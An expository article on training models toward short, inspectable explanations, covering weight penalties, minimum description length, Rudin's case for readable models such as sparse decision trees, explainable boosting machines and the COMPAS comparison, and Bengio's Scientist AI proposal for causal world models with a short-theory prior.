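# Training models towards simple explanations that people can inspect

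## What it means to reward simple explanations in training

Machine learning produces programs from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. These programs usually consist of so many numbers that nobody can read them. One proposed remedy is to penalise complexity during training, so that training favours the simpler of two programs with equally good results. Designers hope that what the program learns will then come in short pieces, each of which a person can read and check without first understanding the rest.

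Statisticians originally adopted complexity penalties mainly because simpler models often predict new cases better. People now also use these penalties to try to make models easier to audit, meaning to examine for errors, hidden dependencies or unwanted behaviour, but they are not guaranteed to work for that purpose.

A model, in this context, is a function with adjustable numbers. In a neural network, the function consists of many small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to units in the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. A procedure runs the model on examples, computes an error score from the difference between its outputs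 and the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats these steps, often millions of times.

### Penalties on weights

An error score alone makes no distinction between a simple model and an elaborate one that gives the same answers. The standard way to make the distinction is to minimise a sum:

error + λ × complexity

The designer chooses λ. Setting it to zero removes the second term, and with a very large value the simplest available model minimises the objective, whatever mistakes it makes. "Simplicity pressure" refers to this penalty and any other part of the training objective, the prior or the architecture that favours less complex models or explanations.

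The designer also chooses how to measure complexity. Three common measures depend only on the weights. L0 counts the nonzero weights. Because a zero weight is the same as a missing connection, L0 comes closest to the everyday idea of a network with few connections. But it changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient to guide small adjustments. L1 sums the absolute values of the weights, and L2 sums their squares.

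L1 and L2 behave differently near zero. As *On the Compression of Neural Networks Using $\ell_0$-Norm Regularization and Weight Pruning* (2021) explains, the L2 pull is proportional to the weight, so it is a hundred times weaker on a weight of 0.01 than on a weight of 1. Weights therefore shrink but seldom reach zero. The L1 pull is the same at every size, so a weight that does little to reduce the error keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. A network's weights are called sparse when most of them are zero.

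According to *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks* (2014), plain gradient steps on an L1 penalty leave many weights near zero but almost none exactly zero. Later layers can amplify the effects of these small weights, so the model may be no simpler than before. A modified update, the shrinkage operator, produces true zeros. L2 also removes more than the textbook account suggests. In many networks, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output. Training under L2 settles on the balance with the smallest penalty, where the two sets of weights have equal magnitudes and the penalty is twice the product of those magnitudes. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that the result acts like an L1-type penalty on whole units and favours solutions in which few units remain active.

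None of the three measures accounts for how much information a weight's digits hold. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a numerically small weight can carry a great deal of information in its later digits. In principle, a network could store its entire training text in the digits of one weight, and L0 would count that weight as 1.

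### Description length

Measuring complexity as description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down in a fixed language, removes the blind spot. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but gets a longer code, because it is written as 1117/50,000 rather than 1/10.

In one of their tests, they took a small network of 113 bits that handles balanced parentheses perfectly and let an evolutionary search modify it under different penalties. With description length as the penalty, the search ended at 113 bits, with a test error 0.1% above the theoretical optimum. Under L1 it ended at 753 bits and 7.5% above the optimum, and under L2 at 1,140 bits and 10.7% above. The comparison somewhat favours description length, because an earlier search under that penalty had found the starting network. Still, it shows that penalising the size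 of weights and penalising information can produce very different networks.

Description lengths also translate into probabilities. If each model's prior (its probability before any data arrive) is proportional to 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, then each extra bit halves the prior. The older penalties also correspond to priors. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) matches L2 with a bell-shaped Gaussian prior on each weight and L1 with a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

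Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the resulting objective as a problem of sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob a model and whatever else he needs to recover the labels with it. Sending the model takes −log₂ of its prior probability in bits. Sending the labels takes −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to them, which is the usual error score for classifiers, expressed in bits. The total length of the message is therefore error plus complexity, with λ = 1. The minimum description length principle is to pick the model that makes this message shortest.

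Suppose each label is yes or no. Rule A takes 20 bits to write down and gets 10% of the labels wrong, while Rule B takes 300 bits and gets 2% wrong. Alice sends a rule and then a list of its exceptions, the method that *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) used for decision trees. If k of the n labels are exceptions, there are "n choose k" possible lists, so specifying one takes log₂(n choose k) bits.

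| Labels | Rule | Bits for the rule | Wrong labels | Bits to list them | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 20 | 10 | 44 | 64 |
| 100 | B | 300 | 2 | 12 | 312 |
| 1,000 | A | 20 | 100 | 464 | 484 |
| 1,000 | B | 300 | 20 | 138 | 438 |

(Alice also has to send k itself, which takes a few more bits, the same number for both rules.)

With 100 labels, rule A has a much smaller total than rule B, but rule B's total is smaller with 1,000 labels, and the switch happens at roughly 860. Alice sends the rule only once, while the list of exceptions keeps growing, so a fixed preference for short rules matters less as data accumulate. Grünwald accepts this consequence in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. He treats the preference for simple models as a sensible strategy for small samples, not as a claim that the world is simple.

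This fading is a problem for somebody who wants a readable rule, but raising λ can counteract it. Quinlan and Rivest's version has parameters that do this, and at the extreme their method returns a tree with a single node, which assigns the most common class to everything. In the example, rule A keeps its lead at 1,000 labels if λ exceeds about 1.17, but at 10,000 labels λ has to exceed about 11.7. Many training procedures do something like this implicitly, because they minimise the average error per example instead of the total. Adding a fixed λ to an average is equivalent to using a λ that grows in proportion to the number of examples. Training then keeps the short rule, along with its mistakes, as the data grows.

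### Short in which language?

Description length depends heavily on which language is fixed. Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, has a short description in a language with exclusive-or gates. One gate computes it for two bits, and nine gates are enough for ten. The first gate combines the first two bits, and each later gate combines the previous result with the next bit.

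Now suppose the language allows only a list of and-clauses joined by "or", such as "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off, or bit 3 is on". A clause that left out one of the ten bits would accept two inputs that differ only in that bit, and one of the two always has an even number of ones. So every clause must mention all ten bits, which means it accepts exactly one input. Of the 1,024 possible inputs, 512 have an odd number of ones, so the list needs 512 clauses. According to Wolfram Science's *[Boolean] formula sizes*, no function of ten bits needs a longer list.

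The flat format does more of the damage than the missing gate. If "and", "or" and "not" may nest inside one another, four of them can replace each exclusive-or, and 36 gates compute the parity of ten bits. (Parity is a lucky case, since most functions of ten bits have no short formula in any of these languages.)

Grünwald describes a theorem that limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given body of data differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. The choice therefore stops mattering with enough data, but the constant can outweigh everything else when there is little. The theorem does not cover restricted formats like the list of clauses. The unit of counting is also a choice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of things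 an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and notes that explanations may rank differently under different forms of simplicity. A designer who wants readable results has to pick a language that the readers know, even if the penalty is easier to compute in another.

Training may also fail to find a short description that exists. Shaw and colleagues tested this by using a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to compute parity. They built one set of weights by hand that scored about 870 bits under their objective and classified every test sequence correctly, including sequences longer than the training ones. When they started from random weights and minimised the same objective, training ended near 2.8 million bits. That network fitted the training examples perfectly but got only 60.4% of the longer sequences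 right, where guessing would get about half. The optimiser failed to find the short solution even though the objective ranked it far ahead.

### Short, inspectable, faithful

People often conflate three properties when they call an explanation "simple". It can be short. Its parts can be inspectable in isolation, meaning that a person can understand and check the role of one part without first understanding the rest. And it can be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computes and does not merely give the same answers as the model on the cases tried. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

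If a log of a network's answers to a million questions is compressed into a zip file, the file is much shorter than the log, but a reader can't understand any part of it. The file also contains only the answers, with nothing about how the network arrived at them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the zip file as its example of compression that does not obviously bring understanding.

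A person may be able to inspect each part of an explanation without being able to follow the whole. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which is perfectly well defined but which no human can meaningfully process. Each condition, say "income above 30,000", is clear by itself. If an analyst fitted the rule to imitate a network's answers, it may also be unfaithful, since the network may reach those answers by another route.

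A full list of a network's weights and the arithmetic that combines them is a faithful explanation of the network, because it specifies exactly what the network computes. But the list is enormous, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight without the others.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check because tests on outputs cannot establish it. For example, one program can compute parity by keeping a running exclusive-or, while another counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd. Both give the same output for every input, but a description of the second program is a false account of how the first works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

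A plausible explanation cannot substitute for one that is faithful to the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and lists brevity, plausibility and fidelity to the model as separate criteria. It warns that fidelity and plausibility need not go together. If a heat map indicates that an image classifier relied on the background of a photograph, either the classifier did so or the method that drew the map went wrong, and a person looking at the map cannot tell which. Experiments are needed to find out how often people misjudge such explanations.

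### Why single units are hard to read

Through superposition, a network can store more concepts than it has units. One unit then takes part in several concepts, so it is hard to read the network unit by unit, the way one reads a rule condition by condition.

Two units can represent three concepts. The two activations are coordinates of a point in a plane, and each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. The reading for a concept's strength is the point's projection onto that concept's direction, or zero if the projection is negative. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two concepts are present together, both at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so both come out at half their true strength. The arrangement therefore works well when concepts rarely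 occur together, but nobody can say what either unit stands for without knowing the whole scheme.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a network's features, its meaningful variables, are generally not its neurons, and that researchers have to posit and discover them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. Superposition also means that a penalty on the number of units can favour a network that is harder to read, because the two-unit network is smaller than one with a separate unit for each concept.

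### Models built to be read, and explanations added later

A model is interpretable by design if its makers built or trained it so that people can read the model itself, without relying on a separate explanation that could misdescribe it. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) describes an example that closely fits the definitions above. The model is a list of if-then rules, chosen using a two-part code like Alice's.

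Barbiero and colleagues describe the general aim as minimising error while keeping the model interpretable to a particular user. They distinguish two ways to do this. A penalty in the training objective encourages interpretability on and near the training data, while an architecture that permits only interpretable models guarantees it for every input. The user matters because a formula that a statistician understands immediately may be opaque to a loan officer.

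A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Examples include a heat map and a thousand-condition rule fitted to a network's answers. The model keeps whatever form gave the best predictions, but the explanation is a separate object, so someone has to show that it is true of the model.

Researchers disagree about how to build models that people can audit. Some argue that people should make important decisions using models small enough to read in full. Others would make the learner favour short theories, through a prior or a penalty measured in bits. A third group keeps neural networks but trains them with very few connections, so that the circuit for a given task (the units and connections that carry it out) is small enough to trace. Many researchers train networks in the ordinary way and try to explain them afterwards. Sceptics of rewarding simplicity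 argue that some relations have no short description in any language people use, and that a learner trained to favour short descriptions will get those relations wrong.

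## The case for models simple enough to read whole

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should make a high-stakes decision with a black box if a readable model predicts as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any person to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Her examples include bail, parole, lending and medicine, where the data often come as tables in which each row is a person or a loan and each column has a meaning, such as age or number of prior arrests. Rudin, her co-author Lesia Semenova, and Rich Caruana's group at Microsoft Research work on models for such data that serve as their own explanations.

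### Why not explain the black box afterwards?

Rudin objects to post hoc explanations mainly because they are unfaithful to the black-box model they explain. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its user does not know which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%.

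Even if a second model matches a model's outputs, it may misdescribe how that model produces them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. A second model that takes race as an input could therefore imitate their predictions fairly well, and it would give the explanation "predicted to be arrested because they are black" for a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. They fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

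This argument works best against imitations of a whole model. A partial description, such as "this score ignores the seriousness of the current charge", can be true without replacing the model. Rudin accepts that such descriptions can be useful but wants people to call approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

She also has practical objections. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could read the model would see that and adjust for it. The score needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable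 alternatives are.

### Optimal sparse decision trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions. The answers for each case lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the prediction. CART, the standard method for building these trees since 1984, picks the question that best separates the cases at each step and never revises an earlier choice. If the first question is poor, the tree may need many more to compensate.

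Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, instead look for the tree that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The dataset covered 7,215 people, and the task was to predict who would be arrested within two years of release. With λ set to 0.005, an extra leaf has to lower the error by at least half a percentage point, which means at least 37 fewer mistakes.

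The trouble is the number of candidates. With ten yes/no inputs, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ trees of up to four levels. Hu and colleagues use a method called branch and bound, which rules out whole families of trees without building them:

1. Take a reasonably good tree, such as CART's, and record its objective as the best so far.
2. Take a candidate tree from a queue and mark some of its leaves as final. Only the other leaves may be split further.
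3. Add up the mistakes in the final leaves and the charge for all the leaves the tree already has. Every tree that grows from this candidate keeps those mistakes and has at least that many leaves, so the sum is a lower bound on the objective of all of them.
4. If the bound is no better than the best objective so far, discard the candidate and everything that could grow from it. Otherwise score it, update the record if it wins, and add its possible extensions to the queue.
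5. When the queue is empty, the recorded tree is optimal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each leaf adds a penalty of 0.005 and the best tree so far has four leaves and misclassifies 30% of cases. Its objective is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. Another four-leaf candidate has final leaves that already misclassify 29.7% of all cases. Its bound is 0.317, which is below 0.32, so the search keeps it. But all trees grown from it have at least five leaves and an objective of at least 0.322, so the search can skip them.

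Another bound uses people whose recorded inputs are identical but whose outcomes differ. No tree can separate them, so the search can count those with the less common outcome as unavoidable mistakes before it builds any trees. In tests by Hu and colleagues, this bound and the one-leaf lookahead in the example shortened the search at least a hundredfold. Other algorithms use the first question to split the data into two separate problems, each with one fewer level to fill. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) builds on this recursion and also approximates the whole set of nearly optimal trees.

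The tree is optimal only in that it has the lowest objective on the training data, for the chosen λ, among trees over yes/no inputs. Someone must first turn a continuous input such as age into yes/no questions. Hu and colleagues found that older methods often reached the optimum or came close. The exact search also takes longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods and found significantly longer training times for those that explicitly optimise sparsity.

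Rudin points out that when a greedy method returns a poor tree, the analyst can't tell whether the method missed a good one or none existed. An exact search helps even when it finds no better tree, because the analyst then knows that the class of trees or λ limits the result.

### Explainable boosting machines

A small tree handles only a few inputs well. When twenty inputs each matter a little, an additive model is often a better fit:

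score = base + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few functions of two inputs

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model built from thousands of very small trees. Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues developed the method behind it.

At the start, every function is zero, and the base reflects the overall frequency of the outcome. Training computes each case's residual, the gap between the true outcome and the current prediction. It then fits a small tree to the residuals using only the first input, say age, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the function for age. It recomputes the residuals and does the same for each remaining input in turn, then returns to age and repeats the cycle many times. Because every tree in the age function uses only age, the trees add up to a single step function of age, which fits on one graph no matter how many trees there are. Adding only a small fraction of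 each tree keeps training from attributing an effect shared by several inputs entirely to whichever comes first.

The procedure then freezes the one-input functions and ranks pairs of inputs by how much a rough two-input fit would reduce the remaining errors. The designer decides how many pairs to keep, and the procedure fits them in turn to the residuals, so they capture only what the one-input functions could not. Each pair's fitted function is shown as a heat map.

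To make a prediction, a reader looks up the person's value on each graph and adds the heights. For a yes/no outcome, the total is a score that converts into a probability through 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The numbers below are invented, for a model that predicts whether a borrower will default:

| Term | This borrower | Contribution (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | | −2.0 |
| Age | 30 | +0.3 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | +0.9 |
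| Years in current job | 1 | +0.4 |
| Debt share and years in job, as a pair | 45% and 1 | +0.2 |
| Total | | −0.2 |

A score of −0.2 corresponds to a probability of 45%. Suppose that at a debt share of 20%, the debt graph is at −0.3 and the heat map is at zero. If the same borrower's debt share fell to that level, the score would be −1.6, or a probability of 17%. The explanation is faithful by construction because the model computes its score by adding up these values.

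But the graphs describe the model, which may not match the world. The debt graph, for example, does not show what would happen if a borrower paid off his debts. Rudin (2025) also separates interpretability from causality in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, arguing that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them. Readable graphs still make it easier to notice a suspicious pattern, such as the one Caruana's group found when a pneumonia model gave asthma patients a lower risk of death.

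### Why there may be a simple model to find

Readable models are not much use if they predict badly. The statistician Leo Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin and Semenova argue against him using another of his observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime.

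The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a chosen tolerance θ of the lowest error in its class:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

With θ = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the model class that belongs to this set. The argument is that a large and varied set probably contains at least one simple model.

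Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, first prove a version of this for an artificial case, in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of the complex class is good, a random sample of 500 models has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of containing no good model. Real simple models are not a random sample. Linear models, for instance, resemble one another and may all lie far from the good models.

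Their second proof therefore assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model changes its error only a little. Under these conditions, if the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several separate neighbourhoods of models, each neighbourhood contains a simple one. The result depends mostly on the first condition, which already assumes that simple models can come close to complex ones. They acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the variety of methods and data used in practice, so they suggest a rough test, which is to run several standard methods and compare the results. If all of them perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large and a search for a simple member is worth the effort.

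#### What noise does

Rudin and Semenova attribute large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that the recorded inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether he finds a job, which data collected before his release does not include.

Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of cases and another on 10%, and then random noise flips each outcome with a probability of 20%. The error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. With a tolerance of four points, the noise moves the second model into the Rashomon set. It also makes the remaining gap harder to detect, because with 500 test cases the standard error of the first model's error rate rises from about 1 point to about 1.9.

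How much better the first model is depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcomes really are that unpredictable, it is only three points better. But if clerks recorded a fifth of the outcomes wrongly, the second model still makes twice as many real mistakes as the first, even though the noise hides them.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of steps by which noise leads to simpler models. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors, which widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Analysts notice the gap in validation tests and switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models performs nearly as well as the best.

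They prove the first step for random label flips and several other kinds of noise. For the second, they prove a bound that grows with the variance, but nobody can calculate it in practice because it depends on the whole population. They simulated the analyst's choice on four datasets, and validation led to shallower trees as the noise increased. They prove the last step for complete trees under certain assumptions and also report measurements on 19 datasets. For ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, they prove directly that adding noise to the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio.

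The general claim that noise produces large Rashomon sets is still a conjecture. It has good experimental support, but Semenova and colleagues write that it mostly lacks tight theoretical bounds. A higher Rashomon ratio is also ambiguous, because the ratio can rise when the class shrinks even if the number of good models falls. In a second experiment, they avoided this problem by keeping the class fixed. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the good trees of depth four, and the count increased on average.

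A simpler model may still be unreadable. In the same study, validation also selected fewer trees for boosted ensembles as noise grew, but an ensemble cut from 500 trees to 200 would still be too large for anyone to read.

Rudin's experience fits the theory. From 2007 her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes. Engineers at the power company could read the linear model, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac, who reported in 2001 that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin advocates simple models and chose both cases,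 so they show that such models can match complex ones, but not how often they do.

The noise argument also implies that it is easier to replace a black box with a simple model than to explain it with one. Real outcomes are noisy labels, and noise makes it more likely that a simple model will be about as accurate as a complex one. When a simple model is trained to imitate a network, its labels are the network's outputs, which contain no noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that explaining a model already chosen will generally involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, while learning from real, noisy labels will not.

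However, similarly accurate models in a large Rashomon set can classify many people differently. Two models that each misclassify 30% of people can disagree about as many as 60% of them. Choosing the readable model therefore determines which people are misclassified, and the data alone can't show that its reasons are better than those of the other models.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list for predicting arrest within two years of release:

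1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS, an algorithm that minimises errors plus a penalty for each rule, found this list and proved it optimal for its objective in under a minute. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS are about equally accurate, with similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The list uses age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Neither is likely to predict very well. On ProPublica's re-arrest data, the optimal tree that Hu and colleagues found with λ = 0.005 classified 66.90% of cases correctly.

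Anyone can audit the list in a minute and find strange predictions. It predicts arrest for a man of 20 with no record, but not for a man of 24 with three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for a woman of 20 with two prior offences, then predicts arrest when she turns 21. The list may be as accurate as COMPAS overall and still treat individuals in ways few judges would defend, but here people can at least see the problem and object.

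The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin concedes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. So the comparison shows that a secret questionnaire with many inputs gains little over three rules, but it isn't direct evidence about neural networks. Rudin does cite separate studies in which standard machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at this task. CORELS also had an advantage because it learned its rules from Broward County data, whereas COMPAS was a general product for use across the country.

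The list also gives only a yes or a no, while COMPAS gives a graded risk. A short scoring system easily fixes this. Rudin prints one with five yes/no items, four worth one point each and one worth minus one. The total corresponds to a risk of re-arrest within three years, ranging from 11.9% to 95.3%. But no readable format can fix the labels in the data, because all these models predict arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

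### Inputs without a readable meaning

Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful columns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a row of 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. A decision tree with four questions about these numbers would be short and faithful, but a reader couldn't learn what is in the picture from a question like "is pixel 20,117 brighter than 0.4?" The answer also changes if the object moves slightly. Sound waves and other raw signals have the same problem.

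Text looks more promising because words have meanings. An additive model can give each word its own weight, and a person can check any of the weights. However, the model scores "not bad" by adding the weights for "not" and "bad", so it can't account for how "not" changes the meaning of "bad". Adding weights for pairs of words would handle that phrase, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs, and many sentences depend on more than two words at once.

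Rudin attributes the success of neural networks on images and language to the absence of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so the Rashomon argument gives less reason to expect a simple model to do well. This explanation works reasonably well for images but not for all of language. Many different words can follow the same sentence, so predicting the next word is noisy by her definition, yet large networks are still far better at it than small models. Noise is evidently not enough for a simple model to do well. The theory also requires simple models that can come close to the good complex ones, and nobody has found any for language.

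For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network, for example through case-based reasoning, where the model classifies a new case by its similarity to stored examples. People can look at the examples, but a network still has to compute the similarity, and that part remains unread. A readable model that takes concepts such as "has a beak" as inputs has the same limitation, because something has to detect the beak.

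### Too many terms to read

Even when its columns are meaningful, a model can be "readable" in two senses. Billa and colleagues class optimal sparse trees as simulatable, because a person can work through the whole model, and explainable boosting machines as decomposable, because a person can make sense of each part. An additive model with 50 inputs has 50 graphs and 1,225 possible pairs of inputs. A reader can follow any prediction as a sum, but hardly anyone will study all the graphs and remember how they combine.

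Reading the graphs one at a time can also mislead. Semenova and colleagues mention a linear model that contains both age in years and age in days. Countless combinations of the two coefficients give identical predictions. One graph can slope downwards while the other slopes upwards more steeply, so a reader who sees only the first will conclude that risk falls with age when the model predicts that it rises. Prior arrests and prior convictions overlap enough to cause a milder version of the problem. Readers can therefore interpret each graph of an additive model on its own only to the extent that the model's inputs are not strongly related.

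Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka go further in this direction in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*. Their deep network generates a new linear model for each case, so a person can read how any one prediction was made but not the rule that produces the weights. Rudin prefers models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. For additive models, that means penalizing each term, as the tree objective penalizes each leaf. The penalty also removes most duplicates, because a second copy of age adds as much penalty as the first and corrects no mistakes. But if forty weak inputs each contribute a little, a model that fits on a card has to leave most of them out.

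## The case for a learner that prefers short theories

Rudin wants people to be able to read a whole model, which limits how much the model can contain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, would let the model be as large as its subject requires, provided it consists of small pieces that people can read one at a time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain its data with causal theories and treat short theories as more probable than long ones.

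Their main purpose is safety. They want an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, so that people can use it to vet the actions of AI systems that do pursue goals. They also consider it a core requirement that people understand why the system gives a particular answer, and they expect the preference for short theories to help.

### One network for theories and one for answers

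Scientist AI has two parts, both neural networks. The world model writes down theories about what causes what, and the inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

The world model does not settle on a single best theory. It samples theories with a probability proportional to

2^(−L) × probability of the data under the theory

The first factor is the description-length prior, where L is the theory's length in bits. It sets no maximum length, but a theory ten bits longer than another has to make the data 1,024 times as probable to score equally well.

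Sampling matters when several theories fit the data. Suppose two theories fit equally well, but only one predicts that a certain action will do harm. Ordinary training could settle on either one and produce a confident but wrong prediction. The inference machine is supposed to average over all the theories, weighted by their probabilities, so a harm predicted by a theory with a probability of 30% still affects its prediction.

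Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because a subject can have short rules and difficult consequences. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing Go well takes a large network. The equations of physics are also short, but using them to calculate a molecule's properties can take an enormous simulation. Only the rules, which the world model contains, need to be readable. The inference machine can be large without needing much more real data, because it can train on as many simulated examples as the world model can generate with the available computing power.

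Go is an easy case for the proposal, because people had already written down the rules and no learner had to discover them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods with an explicit world model have generally been less successful when the system has to learn that model.

### Why short theories should have small parts

A theory in this system consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has one mechanism, which lists the variable's direct causes and gives its probability for every combination of those causes. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favour many specialised mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible.

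The savings can be huge. Take 20 yes/no variables. A single table of all their combinations has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, and since the entries must add up to one, 1,048,575 of them are free. Now suppose each variable depends directly on at most three others. Three yes/no causes have eight combinations, so a mechanism needs at most eight probabilities and the whole theory at most 160. (If the graph of causes has no loops, the maximum is really 143, because some variable has to come first and have no causes, the next can have only one, and the next only two.)

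At ten bits per probability, the table takes about 10.5 million bits. The mechanisms take at most 1,600 bits, plus about 220 to name the causes. If the two descriptions fitted the data equally well, no realistic amount of evidence could overcome that difference.

Shorter theories will fit as well as longer ones only if each variable depends on few others. A binary variable with ten binary direct causes needs 1,024 probabilities, unless some shorter rule summarises them. A theory that leaves out seven of the ten causes is shorter but makes the data less probable, and with enough data the learner will favour the fuller theory. A prior for short theories therefore helps the learner find small mechanisms only where they exist. Bengio and colleagues point out that scientists have generally explained the world through such mechanisms, which is some reason for optimism, although scientists have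 also mostly studied subjects where this method works.

By the same arithmetic, a learner with this prior would invent hidden variables. A table for 19 symptoms has 524,287 free entries. If all the symptoms come from one disease and are otherwise unrelated, a theory that adds the disease as a twentieth variable needs only 39 numbers: one for how common the disease is, and two for how common each symptom is with the disease and without it. The hidden variable makes the theory shorter and, if it gets a sensible name, easier to understand.

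People can almost inspect mechanisms of this kind one at a time. "The grass is wet if it rained or the sprinkler ran" is a claim about three variables, and a gardener can check it without knowing what causes rain. If the climate becomes drier, the mechanism for rain changes but the one for wet grass does not. The graphs of an additive model lack this independence when the model's inputs overlap.

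However, a short theory may get the causes backwards. If rain and wet grass are the only variables, "rain causes wet grass" and "wet grass causes rain" each need three probabilities. Both theories can fit any set of observations equally well, so the learner can't use the prior or the fit to choose between them. Someone has to intervene, for instance by hosing the lawn to see whether it rains, or the learner needs more variables that distinguish the two theories. Until then, the world model should keep both, and a reader who sees only one sampled theory may see the wrong one.

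### When there is no short theory

In some fields, people have found no compact theory and instead fit a machine learning model to the data. Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI would still be more readable there than a single large network. The world model could break the problem into mechanisms and give a complex numerical formula for the difficult ones. As a last resort, it could specify the parameters of a trained predictor for one mechanism. People could then see which variables go into that mechanism and what comes out, but not how the predictor computes the output.

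The prior discourages using a trained predictor in place of a short formula, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best short formula for a mechanism takes 200 bits, while a small trained predictor has 1,000 weights of eight bits each. The predictor is 7,800 bits longer, which reduces its prior probability by a factor of 2⁷⁸⁰⁰. If its better predictions save a tenth of a bit per case, the savings equal the extra length after 78,000 cases, and beyond that the predictor has the higher posterior probability.

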